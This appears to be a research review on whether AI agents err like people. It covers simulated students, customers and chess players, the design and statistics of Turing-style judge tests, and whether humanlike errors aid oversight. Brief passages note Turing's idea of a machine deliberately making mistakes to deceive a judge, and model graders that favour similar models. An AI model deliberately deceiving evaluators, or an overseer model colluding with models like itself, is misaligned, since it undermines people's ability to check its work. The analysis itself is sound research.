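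*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) found that models had some success at naming the wrong option students choose most often, but much less at naming the one they choose least often. The training method in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) made a model's wrong answers match expert-written ones with 64.6% higher precision. However, the expert-written answers are those that experts expect students to choose, and students may not choose them.

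A model can reach the same wrong answer as a student through reasoning no student would follow. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 played a seventh-grader who had answered 4 to a problem about a package of plastic spoons. The model worked out the correct answer, 10, and then added a step to turn it into 4.

Feedback can also show whether a misconception lies behind the answer. A student who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger should respond to an explanation of borrowing, but not to advice about a mistake they didn't make. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had seven models play students who had given a wrong answer, then gave them feedback that addressed either the misconception behind it or a different one. The simulated students did not respond in line with the misconception they were supposed to hold.

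### Simulated novice programmers

Newer models are better at imitating a mistake when someone describes it to them. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tested 13 models on 30 known misconceptions about Python. One is that Python always evaluates both halves of an "and" condition, but it actually skips the second if the first is false. For each of 60 questions, the models had to choose the answer that someone with a given misconception would choose. Claude Opus 5 did so 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.0%.

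A version of Qwen3 tuned for writing code reached only 45.0%, while the ordinary version of similar size reached 86.7%. In its reasoning, the coding model started from the misconception and then switched midway to solving the problem.

The study used no student answers, and a language model wrote the questions. Half of the questions were true-or-false, so any wrong answer to those counted as the misconception. The results show that strong models can follow a description of an error, which is easier than predicting which errors a class of beginners will make.

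Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) made that harder comparison in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*. They had five models write faulty answers to 37 exercises and compared the answers with about 74,000 distinct faulty programs by students in an introductory course at Virginia Tech. For each generated program, they found the most similar student program and counted the changes to the code's structure needed to turn one into the other. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 16 changes in its best setting, while GPT-5 averaged at least 80 in every setting.

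Two of the paper's authors also judged whether programs were written by Claude Sonnet 4 or by students, without being told which. They judged 83.7% of the model's programs to be human. The paper doesn't report how often they judged real student code to be human. If they called nearly everything human, the 83.7% would be weak evidence that the model's programs resemble students' programs.

The mix of bugs differed clearly between the model and the students. Faulty conditions made up 46% of the model's bugs and 25% of the students'. Errors at boundaries, such as running a loop once too often, made up 22% of the model's bugs and 12% of the students'. The residual category, which included muddled programs with several faults, contained 7% of the model's programs and 28% of the students'. About a third of the model's bugs would have to change type to match the students' mix.

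Some of this gap comes from the instructions, which asked for exactly one bug in each program. The annotators rated the model's bugs as more plausible than the students' own (an average of 4.27 out of 5, against 3.78), apparently because each showed a single clear misconception. A generated bug can therefore look like a typical beginner's mistake even though the full set of programs doesn't resemble the work of a class of beginners.

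Without such instructions, models tend to make too few errors. *KASER* (2026) found that prompted models wrote overly correct code when simulating students whose past work showed little skill. Training a model on profiles of what each student knew made its predicted errors more like that student's.

### Students and experts in a guessing game

Some games let researchers compare agents with novices and experts without an exam. In one, two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the player closer to two-thirds of their average wins. If they choose 30 and 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30, so 30 wins. The lower number always wins, so 0 never loses. In an earlier experiment, only 11.9% of first-year students chose 0, compared with 37.7% of experts recruited at economics and psychology conferences.

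*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared these people with agents built on two Claude models, the small Haiku 3.5 from 2024 and the larger Sonnet 3.7 from 2025. Some agents just chose a number, while others first wrote down what they expected the opponent to do. The researchers also varied how much they told each agent about its own background.

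The measure was how many steps of reasoning a guess implies. A player who expects a random opponent to average 50 and takes two-thirds of that chooses 33, which is one step. Taking two-thirds again gives 22, which is two steps. By this measure, the most elaborate Haiku agent came within 0.02 steps of the human average.

Its guesses were still spread quite differently from people's. They would have to move by an average of 16 points on the 100-point scale to match the human distribution. The best agent on this measure, which had no background description, was 14 points away. Across both cohorts, 23% of people chose 0, and no agent came close to that share. One Sonnet agent did so 52% of the time, and the other eleven agents at most 11%.

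The agents were told to play a student or an expert. Those that answered in one step usually came closer to the experts' level of reasoning, because they reasoned too well for students. Those that first considered the opponent missed both levels by similar amounts. Agents playing experts chose 0 more often than agents playing students, just as human experts chose it more often than human students.

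Even the best match to either cohort was off by about 14 to 16 points. Interpreting that gap requires knowing how far apart the students' and experts' guesses were. If the two cohorts were only 14 points apart, for example, an agent could miss the students by 15 points and be just as close to the experts.

### Simulated customers

Developers increasingly use language models to play customers when testing other AI systems. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked this practice in *Lost in Simulation* using τ-Bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order. They chose 18 tasks that GPT-4o, playing both agent and customer, had completed anywhere from zero to five times in five attempts. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer.

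Over these tasks, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45% of the time with Americans, but the two rates differed more task by task. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39% of the Americans. The average gap was 15 percentage points.

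Chance in how the tasks were selected probably explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks. A task with a 20% success rate will produce five failures in a row about a third of the time, so it can look impossible when it isn't. This effect cannot easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

The average gap was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study grouped people by dialect, age and country rather than skill, but a simulated novice could mislead developers in the same way. It might succeed as often as real novices on average but struggle with different tasks.

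### Comparing doctors without a rating

Medicine, like other fields outside chess, lacks data on errors across levels of expertise. More than 300 medical students answered each of the licensing questions that Li and colleagues used, which is enough to estimate how hard each question is for students. But the data include no specialists, so they can't show whether a model's errors are more like a beginner's or an experienced doctor's.

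Comparing errors by seniority would require trainees and specialists to diagnose the same cases. The most useful cases would be those that trainees often miss but specialists rarely do. A model that fails on these cases errs like a trainee, even if its overall accuracy equals a specialist's.

Getting enough decisions from each doctor is difficult. Two doctors, one right 75% of the time and the other 80%, could each easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 cases right. A regular chess player, by contrast, makes thousands of recorded moves. The guessing game has only one number from each person, so nobody can tell how much of the variation would remain if the same people played again.

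Labels such as "trainee" and "expert" are also much coarser than a rating. The experts in the guessing game had attended relevant conferences, yet 62% of them didn't choose the number that cannot lose. Doctors with the same job title may differ just as much, because two specialists with equal seniority can have seen very different patients. Researchers could use item response theory to measure ability instead of relying on titles, but only if the doctors have answered enough questions in common or questions of known difficulty.

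Experts may also disagree about the right answer. Suppose two specialists diagnose 100 scans and differ on 15 of them. A model could agree with one on 90 scans and with the other on 80, so its error rate would be 10% or 20% depending on whose diagnoses count as correct. A biopsy or the later course of the illness can sometimes show which diagnosis was right, but many patients never have the necessary test. For the remaining cases, researchers can ask many specialists and use log loss to compare the model's probabilities with the share who gave each diagnosis. This score measures how well the model reflects specialist opinion, including any mistakes most specialists share.

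## Judge tests: can anyone tell the agent from a person of the same level?

In a judge test, people watch an agent or play against it, then say whether it is a person or a machine. The test needs no access to the agent's probabilities and no answer key, so researchers can use it even where experts disagree about the right answer. It also covers behaviour the other measures leave out, such as how long an agent thinks and when it resigns.

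### Turing's chess game

Turing's first version of the test was a game of chess. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) quote it in *Turing's First Imitation Game* from a 1948 report unpublished in his lifetime. A judge plays either another person or a "paper machine", a set of rules that an operator works through by hand. The paper machine was to play "a not very bad game", while the judge and the human opponent were both to be "rather poor chess players". Turing thought the judge might find it quite hard to tell which opponent was which. He said he had tried a version himself but gave no figures.

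The test therefore fixed a skill level from the start, for the judge as well as the opponent. Temtsin and Bartneck suggest that Turing wanted weak players because they rely more on search than on recognising familiar positions, which makes their play more like a machine's. A simpler reason is that the paper machine was only passable, so strength alone would have distinguished it from a good player.

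In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced chess with written conversation. His sample exchange includes a request to add 34957 and 70764. The reply, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low and is what a person would get by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reads the slip as deliberate, and a later passage in the paper supports this reading. Turing answers the objection that a machine's "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would expose it by saying that the machine would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the judge.

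The same paper contains an early form of sampled play. To imitate a slightly inexact analogue calculator, Turing proposes that a digital computer give pi as a value chosen at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%.

Turing set a relative pass mark. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) explains that he began with a game in which a judge has to tell a man from a woman. He then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

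### Designing a judge test

Judges can see one player at a time, or a person and a machine side by side. Pairs prevent judges from favoring "human" or "machine" as an answer, but they also make the task easier. Suppose judges' impressions of how human a player seems follow a bell curve, and the machine's average is one standard deviation below the human average. A judge who sees single clips and uses the best possible cut-off is right 69% of the time. A judge who picks the more human-looking clip of a pair is right 76% of the time. Scores from the two formats therefore aren't directly comparable.

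The human players should be about as skilled as the machine. Otherwise judges can identify the machine by its strength, and the test shows little about its errors.

Longer samples make rare oddities easier to catch. As calculated earlier, an agent that blunders badly on 2% of its moves does so in over half of 40-move games, but in only about 10% of five-move clips. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a chess test that uses clips of five moves by each side, taken from middlegames and endgames. An agent could pass many such clips without showing its worst habits. The test also offers "neither" as an answer when both players are human. If the option appears only then, it reveals that both are human.

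Researchers also have to decide whether judges can see how long each move took. A test of moves alone should fix the time per move, because an engine can find a brilliant move in under a second and judges could identify it by its speed. The timing should stay visible if the test covers the agent's whole behaviour.

### Why failing to beat chance proves little

Suppose judges see 100 pairs and correctly pick the person in 55. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about five percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%. This result doesn't show that the judges beat chance, but their true accuracy could easily be 60%. If an agent passes whenever the interval includes 50%, a small test makes passing easier, because fewer judgements make the interval wider.

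An equivalence test requires positive evidence that judges cannot tell the agent from a person. Before collecting data, researchers choose a range of accuracy that counts as practically the same as guessing, such as 45% to 55%. The agent passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy lies inside that range. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. If judges are correct 55 times out of 100, the interval is 47% to 63%, so the agent fails.

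Such tests need many judgements. For an agent that really is indistinguishable to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of m on each side of 50%:

number of judgements ≈ 2.14 / m²

The test needs 214 pairs for a margin of 10 points and about 860 for a margin of five. With very large samples, the agent can pass even if judges beat chance. If judges are right on 5,200 of 10,000 pairs, the interval is about 51% to 53%, which excludes 50% but lies well inside either margin.

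The formula assumes that the judgements are independent. If 100 people judge the same six pairs, one clumsy moment in one clip can affect 100 judgements.

When judges see one player at a time, the rate at which they judge the agent to be human should be compared with the rate for real people. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, instead treats any score above 50% as a sign that judges cannot tell machines from people. If judges accept 70% of real people as human, a machine accepted 55% of the time would pass that test despite being less convincing than a person.

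### Video-game navigation

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed 60 judges pairs of short videos of a character running to a target in a large 3D game. They had trained two agents by trial and error until both reached the target reliably. They cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos because players had stood still while ending the recording.

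Judges picked the person over one agent 84% of the time and over a second agent 77% of the time. The first agent received a coarse image of its surroundings as well as its position. Yet when judges compared the two agents directly, 78% of those who had also seen the first agent next to people found it more human than the second, as did 62% of those who had seen the second agent next to people. Judgements of how human an agent looks can therefore depend on what else the judge has seen.

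Other results are more consistent. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) compared people with agents, and agents with one another, on four tasks. The two comparisons ranked the agents in the same order, except that two agents switched places.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) repeated the navigation test with online workers and added a third agent. They penalised this agent in training for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly, and let it turn by smaller angles. The median judge was right on 83% of pairs for each of the older agents and on 50% for the new one.

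Milani and colleagues count this as a pass because the 95% interval for the median includes 50%. That criterion is easier to meet with a small sample, and the median is a coarse measure here because each judge saw only six pairs. If every judge had a true accuracy of 57%, just over half would still get three or fewer pairs right, and the median would be 50%. The published interval runs from 50% to 50%, but that apparent precision mostly reflects how few different scores a judge could get. The fall from 83% is large, so the redesign very probably helped, but the result doesn't rule out a modest ability to spot the agent.

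Judges most often explained their decisions by citing how smoothly the character moved, how purposeful it seemed and how it responded to its surroundings. Accurate judges more often took smooth movement as a sign of a person, while inaccurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected machines to move perfectly. Judges were about as confident in judging the new agent as in judging one of the agents they usually correctly identified as machines.

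The question caused some confusion. Judges had to say which video showed movement more like a human's in the real world, but of the 53 explanations the researchers examined, 11 were clearly about how people play video games and only two about how people really move.

### Judge tests in chess

In *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024), 24 players each played eight blitz games, two against each of four opponents. One opponent was a person rated the equivalent of 1136 on Lichess. The others were the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players, Stockfish at level 4 of 20, and Stockfish at full strength. Every game started from a roughly even position after nine moves, and the opponent always took about 10 seconds per move, so players couldn't use timing as a clue.

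| Opponent | Games in which players judged it human | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 34 of 48 | 71% |
| Maia | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 of 48 | 25% |

Players called their opponent human in half of all games, although the opponent was human in only a quarter. They were right 60% of the time, while always answering "engine" would have been right 75% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor summary of this test, and the differences between opponents are more informative.

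Maia's result was within one game of the person's, and the two were meant to be similar in strength. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 16 points in Maia's favour to about 20 points in the person's favour. Showing that the true gap is under 10 points would take roughly 360 games against each. The same person played all 48 human games, so the test compares Maia with one individual, who may have been easier or harder to recognise than other players at that level.

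Players usually lost to full-strength Stockfish, so they could identify it by its strength alone. The weakened version was a little stronger than the average participant, so strength may have helped reveal it too. Its errors also stood out. It is programmed to play an inferior move occasionally, and players used words like "strange" and "weird" more often in games against it than in any others.

Players also drew opposite conclusions from blunders. Some took a blunder as proof that their opponent was human, because they thought engines don't blunder, while others thought it was the kind of mistake a programmer would build in. If such beliefs affect the verdicts, results could change as players learn that some programs imitate human mistakes, even if the programs stay the same.

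The trials of Allie were much larger, but the players knew they were facing a bot, so the trials did not test detection. In a survey after the games, Zhang and colleagues found that 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The survey did not cover human opponents, so we don't know how many players would have strongly agreed about a real person. The gap in enjoyment was wider, with 38.6% for Allie and 27.5% for Maia.

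The Maia project's website, Maia Chess, has a public game called Bot-or-Not, in which users study a chess game and guess which player was the bot. The site keeps a rating history for people who play Bot-or-Not, according to its *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025). These records could show how detection varies with the judge's ability, but the site does not appear to have published overall results.

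Zhang and colleagues suggest a blind test in which players face either an AI or a person of similar rating. Nobody appears to have run one at several skill levels. The only answer so far is a rough one for chess at a rating of around 1100, where players judged Maia to be human about as often as they judged the real person to be.

### Do stronger judges do better?

Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines, but judges could still be experts in the task. A strong chess player, for example, might notice unnatural moves that a beginner would miss.

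Eisma and colleagues correlated each player's rating with how often that player judged an opponent to be human. The correlation was −0.37 for full-strength Stockfish, meaning stronger players tended to identify it as an engine more often, while for Maia it was 0.38, meaning stronger players tended to mistake it for a human more often. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because with 24 players it would have to reach about 0.40 in either direction.

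The researchers suggest that strong players recognised Maia's moves as human but did not realise that an engine could produce them. Strong players may instead have found Maia weak and assumed that weak opponents are human. The correlation of −0.12 for the human opponent, who was also weak, counts against this second explanation, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

In the navigation study, Milani and colleagues found no relationship between judges' accuracy and their experience with video games. They suspect this is because everyone knows how people walk and run, and they expect experience to matter more in a full game.

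*Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, a blog post about an informal test with five chess players, reports that 73% of guesses were right and that a player rated as high as 2100 guessed wrong. The test is too small to show much, but it fits the other results. None of these studies shows that skill at a task helps judges detect an agent built to imitate people.

### Classifiers as judges

Researchers can also train a classifier to do the judging, using recordings labelled as human or machine, and then test it on new recordings. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) includes a method of this kind that learns from data alone to separate players from bots.

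Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers, using human videos from four players, and tested them on videos from three other players and new runs by the agents. Their accuracy on the test videos ranged from 58% to 85%. The two best classifiers used only the character's position at each moment. Those that used images did worse, probably because they had learned incidental details of the training videos.

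The judges' accuracies of 84% and 77% on pairs of videos correspond to about 76% and 70% on single videos under the bell-curve assumption above, so the best classifiers probably did better than a typical judge. But the judges did better as a group, since the majority picked the person in every person-agent pair. The classifiers were poor at predicting which of the two agents people would find more human. Devlin and colleagues advise against rewarding agents for fooling such a classifier, because the agents can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

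A classifier's main advantage is that it can add up small differences over many decisions. In the earlier example position, 55%, 30% and 15% of players choose the three moves. Suppose a judge sees one move, which is equally likely to come from a person or an agent. If p is the share of people who choose a move and q is the agent's probability for it, then:

best possible accuracy = ½ + ¼ Σ |p − q|

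Against top-choice play, this gives an accuracy of 0.5 + (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15)/4, or 72.5%. After ten such positions, a judge who knew the shares would be right almost every time, because a person would choose the most popular move in all ten only 0.25% of the time. A human judge doesn't know the shares and would probably see ten sensible moves. Against an agent that samples its moves faithfully from the shares, even the best possible judge could only guess.

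A real classifier can also score 50% because it is weak. To check this, researchers can test whether it detects an agent known to play unlike people, such as a weakened engine.

The method described earlier for identifying players from their games also adds up small differences, and chess cheating detectors use the same kind of evidence. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) reports that early detection methods counted how often a player chose an engine's top move, while later ones account for the player's strength and the difficulty of the position. Models such as Maia can now provide the baseline for normal human play, and a player's past games can provide a more personal one.

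Human judges still have an advantage over a classifier when an agent does something that wasn't in the classifier's training data. For example, a judge who has never seen a bot refuse to resign can find the refusal suspicious.

### What judges notice and what they miss

Allie's opponents often complained that it blundered late in the game, but its move-matching accuracy rises towards the end. This is possible because late positions often have an obvious move, which raises the average, while a blunder counts as a single miss, which hardly lowers the average but can decide the game. A player rated 2038 wrote that in two games Allie had lost a piece in a way that "seemed to come out of nowhere".

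Judges also notice timing, but measures based only on moves ignore it. Allie predicts how long a person would think, but players still complained that it sometimes took a long time when there was only one reasonable move. In the blog's test, one player recognised Maia partly because it did not speed up when short of time. However, the organiser caused the delay by relaying Maia's moves by hand.

Some players commented on how Allie's moves fit together. One rated 1940 said it sometimes made moves with no clear plan, and one rated 2004 thought it was too willing to trade pieces when it was already a piece behind. Measures that score each move separately can miss such habits, but each remark came from a single player who knew the opponent was a bot.

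Small differences in error rates are much harder for judges to see. In the clock study described earlier, people blundered on 11.6% of their most hurried moves and the clock-blind model on 9.5%. In a game with ten such moves, each would make about one blunder. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take roughly 3,400 hurried moves from each.

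## Does a humanlike error profile make an agent safer to rely on?

An agent whose mistakes look like a person's can make a good practice opponent, but there are arguments both for and against the idea that it is safer to rely on, for instance in diagnosing patients. The argument for is that people use a system best when they can guess where it will fail. The argument against is that people are bad at catching mistakes they would make themselves, so a system they supervise should fail in different places than they do.

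### The argument from predictability

The first argument has three steps:

1. People decide when to trust a system by expecting it to fail where a person would fail.
2. A system with humanlike errors meets this expectation.
3. People will therefore use such a system where it is reliable and check it where it isn't.

There is good evidence that people expect AI to behave like humans. In laboratory experiments, *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. If a system fails at something people find easy, they expect it to do badly elsewhere, although for an AI this need not follow. In a related experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of an AI's choices were closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose.

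Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), among users who got equally unhelpful answers, those whose answers were less like what a person would expect trusted the chatbot less and used it less. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that making an AI seem human can backfire because it encourages people to expect human strengths and weaknesses that the AI doesn't have.

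*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers used 18,972 such judgements to train a program to predict when people would revise. For randomly chosen questions, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

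Vafa and colleagues then used the program to estimate how well people would predict the successes and failures of eight models. GPT-4 ranked first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the eight scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. With such a heavy weight on wrong answers, a model's score is close to one minus people's average confidence on the questions it got wrong. People were about 62% confident on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and about 61% confident on those the top-scoring model got wrong. If GPT-4 answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, its equal-weight score of 0.569 implies that people were only about 63% confident on the ones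 it got right. The firmer finding is that people could hardly foresee the failures of any of these models, though the one earlier answer they saw gave them little information.

### Do models fail where people expect?

The second step matters only if existing systems often fail in unexpected places. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier". Models can summarise vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages, yet have failed to count the letters in common words or to solve a familiar riddle in new wording. In a similar example from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2 correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football team, then got an almost identical question wrong.

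These examples come from research published in 2023 and 2024, and newer models may well avoid those particular mistakes. In Athreya and Malladi's more recent silhouette study, only new commercial systems both beat the average person and reached the human-human ceiling, so the mismatch may be shrinking, at least for recognising silhouettes.

A more capable system can make more mistakes in use if its abilities don't match what its user expects. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model will make no mistakes if its user gives it only arithmetic.

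### Do people rely less on a system that fails at easy tasks?

Anthis and colleagues tested part of the third step with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches. Each group saw the tool fail on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

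Seeing more errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams mattered much less. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The result doesn't show that failures on easy tasks are harmless. Its margin of error allows a difference of about three cents, which is as much as two extra errors lowered the bids. Participants' stated expectations of AI's usefulness fell more after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never follow news or stories about AI also bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

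People may also have learned little from the demonstration. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid 50 cents times the estimated chance of success. On that basis, the bids imply estimates of 54%, 48% and 42%, when participants had watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. But some may have bid low because they were cautious or doubted their own ability to write the instructions.

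A more basic limit is that the study compared average bids, which measure how much people use a tool, while the argument from predictability is about whether they use it when it is likely to be right. A better test would check whether people bid less on the diagrams where the tool was likely to fail.

Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation for the small difference. The failures followed a simple rule in both versions, so participants could easily learn either pattern. People readily rely on calculators, which have nothing like a person's abilities, because everyone knows what a calculator can and can't do. If this explanation is right, users need to be able to predict an agent's errors, and making those errors humanlike is only one way to help them do so.

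### Chess partners for a weaker teammate

A machine can also anticipate a person's mistakes. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied this in two forms of team chess. Each team had a strong senior partner and a weak junior, usually the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before every move decided which partner would make it, and the two could not consult. In hand and brain, the senior named a type of piece and the junior chose a move with it.

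The opposing team paired the same junior with Leela, set to play at a rating of about 3050. The researchers built three senior partners:

- The expector looks two half-moves ahead and picks the move with the best expected result, allowing for the chance that a junior will make the next moves.
- The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations.
- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on games between mixed teams.

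They also tried Maia itself as the senior. The table shows each agent's share of the points, counting a draw as half. The last column shows how the tag-team versions of the agents scored in ordinary chess without partners.

| Senior partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55–56% | 12.5% |
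| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three purpose-built agents were far weaker than Leela, yet they beat it when each side had a weak partner. Maia has the most humanlike errors of the four and was by far the worst senior. The advantage came from combining a model of the junior's errors with enough strength not to repeat them.

In the tag-team games, the expector lost 0.21 percentage points more winning chance per move than Leela. But its junior lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior, so the expector's team came out 0.63 points ahead.

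Much of this advantage came from setting traps for the other team's junior. A version of the expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its own junior scored 57.0%. The 57.0% is a better estimate of how much a strong system gains by choosing moves that a weaker partner can easily follow up.

Two juniors of about equal strength needed different seniors because they made different mistakes. The researchers weakened Stockfish until it played about as well as the 1100 Maia model, then used it as the junior. With this partner, the expector built for Maia scored 44.0%, while one built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55.0%. The expector built for the weakened Stockfish scored 43.5% when its partner was Maia.

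This is the clearest evidence that an error profile matters to a partner, but the juniors were all programs. Hamade and colleagues say the next step is to test with human players. The games also don't show whether people could learn to anticipate a machine's errors in the same way.

### The argument from independent checking

The opposing argument starts from the reviewer:

1. A reviewer catches an error only if they would have got the case right themselves.
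2. The more humanlike a system's errors are, the more of them a human reviewer shares.
3. More of its errors will therefore get past review.

Suppose a system and its reviewer each get 10% of cases wrong. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors. If the two err independently, the reviewer would also get 10 of those cases wrong, so 10 errors, or 1% of all cases, get through.

Now suppose their errors have a kappa of 0.5. By the interpretation of Klein and colleagues, this is as if the system had copied the reviewer's result in half the cases. Both are wrong on 10% of the 500 copied cases, which makes 50 errors, and on 1% of the other 500, which makes 5. The total is 55, or 5.5% of all cases. For any shared error rate e:

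share that both miss = kappa × e + (1 − kappa) × e²

| Kappa | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 1% | 3.25% | 5.5% | 7.75% | 10% |
| Errors the reviewer catches, out of 100 | 90 | 67.5 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 |

A system whose errors were independent of the reviewer's would have to be wrong in 55% of cases before the same reviewer missed as many errors. Such a system would be impractical because the reviewer would have to correct almost half its work, but the comparison shows how much less protection review gives when the system and the reviewer share errors.

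The first premise is only roughly true. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a reviewer may catch a mistake they would have made themselves. Someone who couldn't have written a program can still run it and see it crash. But reviewers also accept wrong answers they would have avoided working alone, because they trust the machine or are in a hurry. The table can therefore overstate or understate the number of errors that get through.

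### Doctors and language models

Medical data show how much errors overlap in practice. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases, with 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians and further diagnoses of the same cases from five language models. A program then merged the lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to those near the top and to more accurate sources.

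One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. The model that missed the fewest cases left the correct diagnosis off its list 34% of the time, compared with 49% for individual physicians. The published figures imply that both missed it in about 24% of cases, whereas independent errors would have produced 17%. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.3, which means the errors overlapped but far from completely.

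Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model had missed, and groups of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, partly because the models made different errors from physicians and partly because they were more accurate.

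These results support the argument from independent checking, with some qualifications. The models always listed five diagnoses, while physicians could stop at one, which makes physicians look more likely to miss the answer. Zöller and colleagues also caution that the benefit is probably smaller in ordinary practice than in these cases, which were chosen partly for their educational value.

The physicians never saw the models' answers, so the study measured the effect of merging independent opinions. A physician who reads a model's diagnosis first may stop looking for alternatives, which would reduce the benefit. The gain was smallest for the best model. The study used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and stronger ones would probably gain less from a physician's help.

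### Can models check one another?

Using a second model as the reviewer is cheaper than hiring a person, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public set of four-option questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

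Any two careful readers would show some of this agreement, because certain wrong answers are tempting. In the earlier example where 80% of people who err choose the same wrong option, two of them agree 66% of the time. Without human answers to the same questions, we can't tell from the 60% figure whether models share more mistakes than people do.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the agreement between accurate models. If the official answer is wrong, two good models will both give the right one, and the comparison will count that as a shared error. These false errors make up a larger share of the total when the models make few real ones.

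Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Suppose the judging model is right on 80% of questions, including all of the 60% that a weaker model gets right. Both are wrong on the remaining 20%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge adds 12 points to the weaker model's score, for a total of 72%. The real judges inflated the scores of weaker models in this way, particularly models from their own company. They also marked down models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

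Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same favouritism when judges graded free-form answers. They measured similarity with a version of kappa that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew from its probabilities. Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would agree 52% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²/3), and the measure subtracts this from observed agreement.

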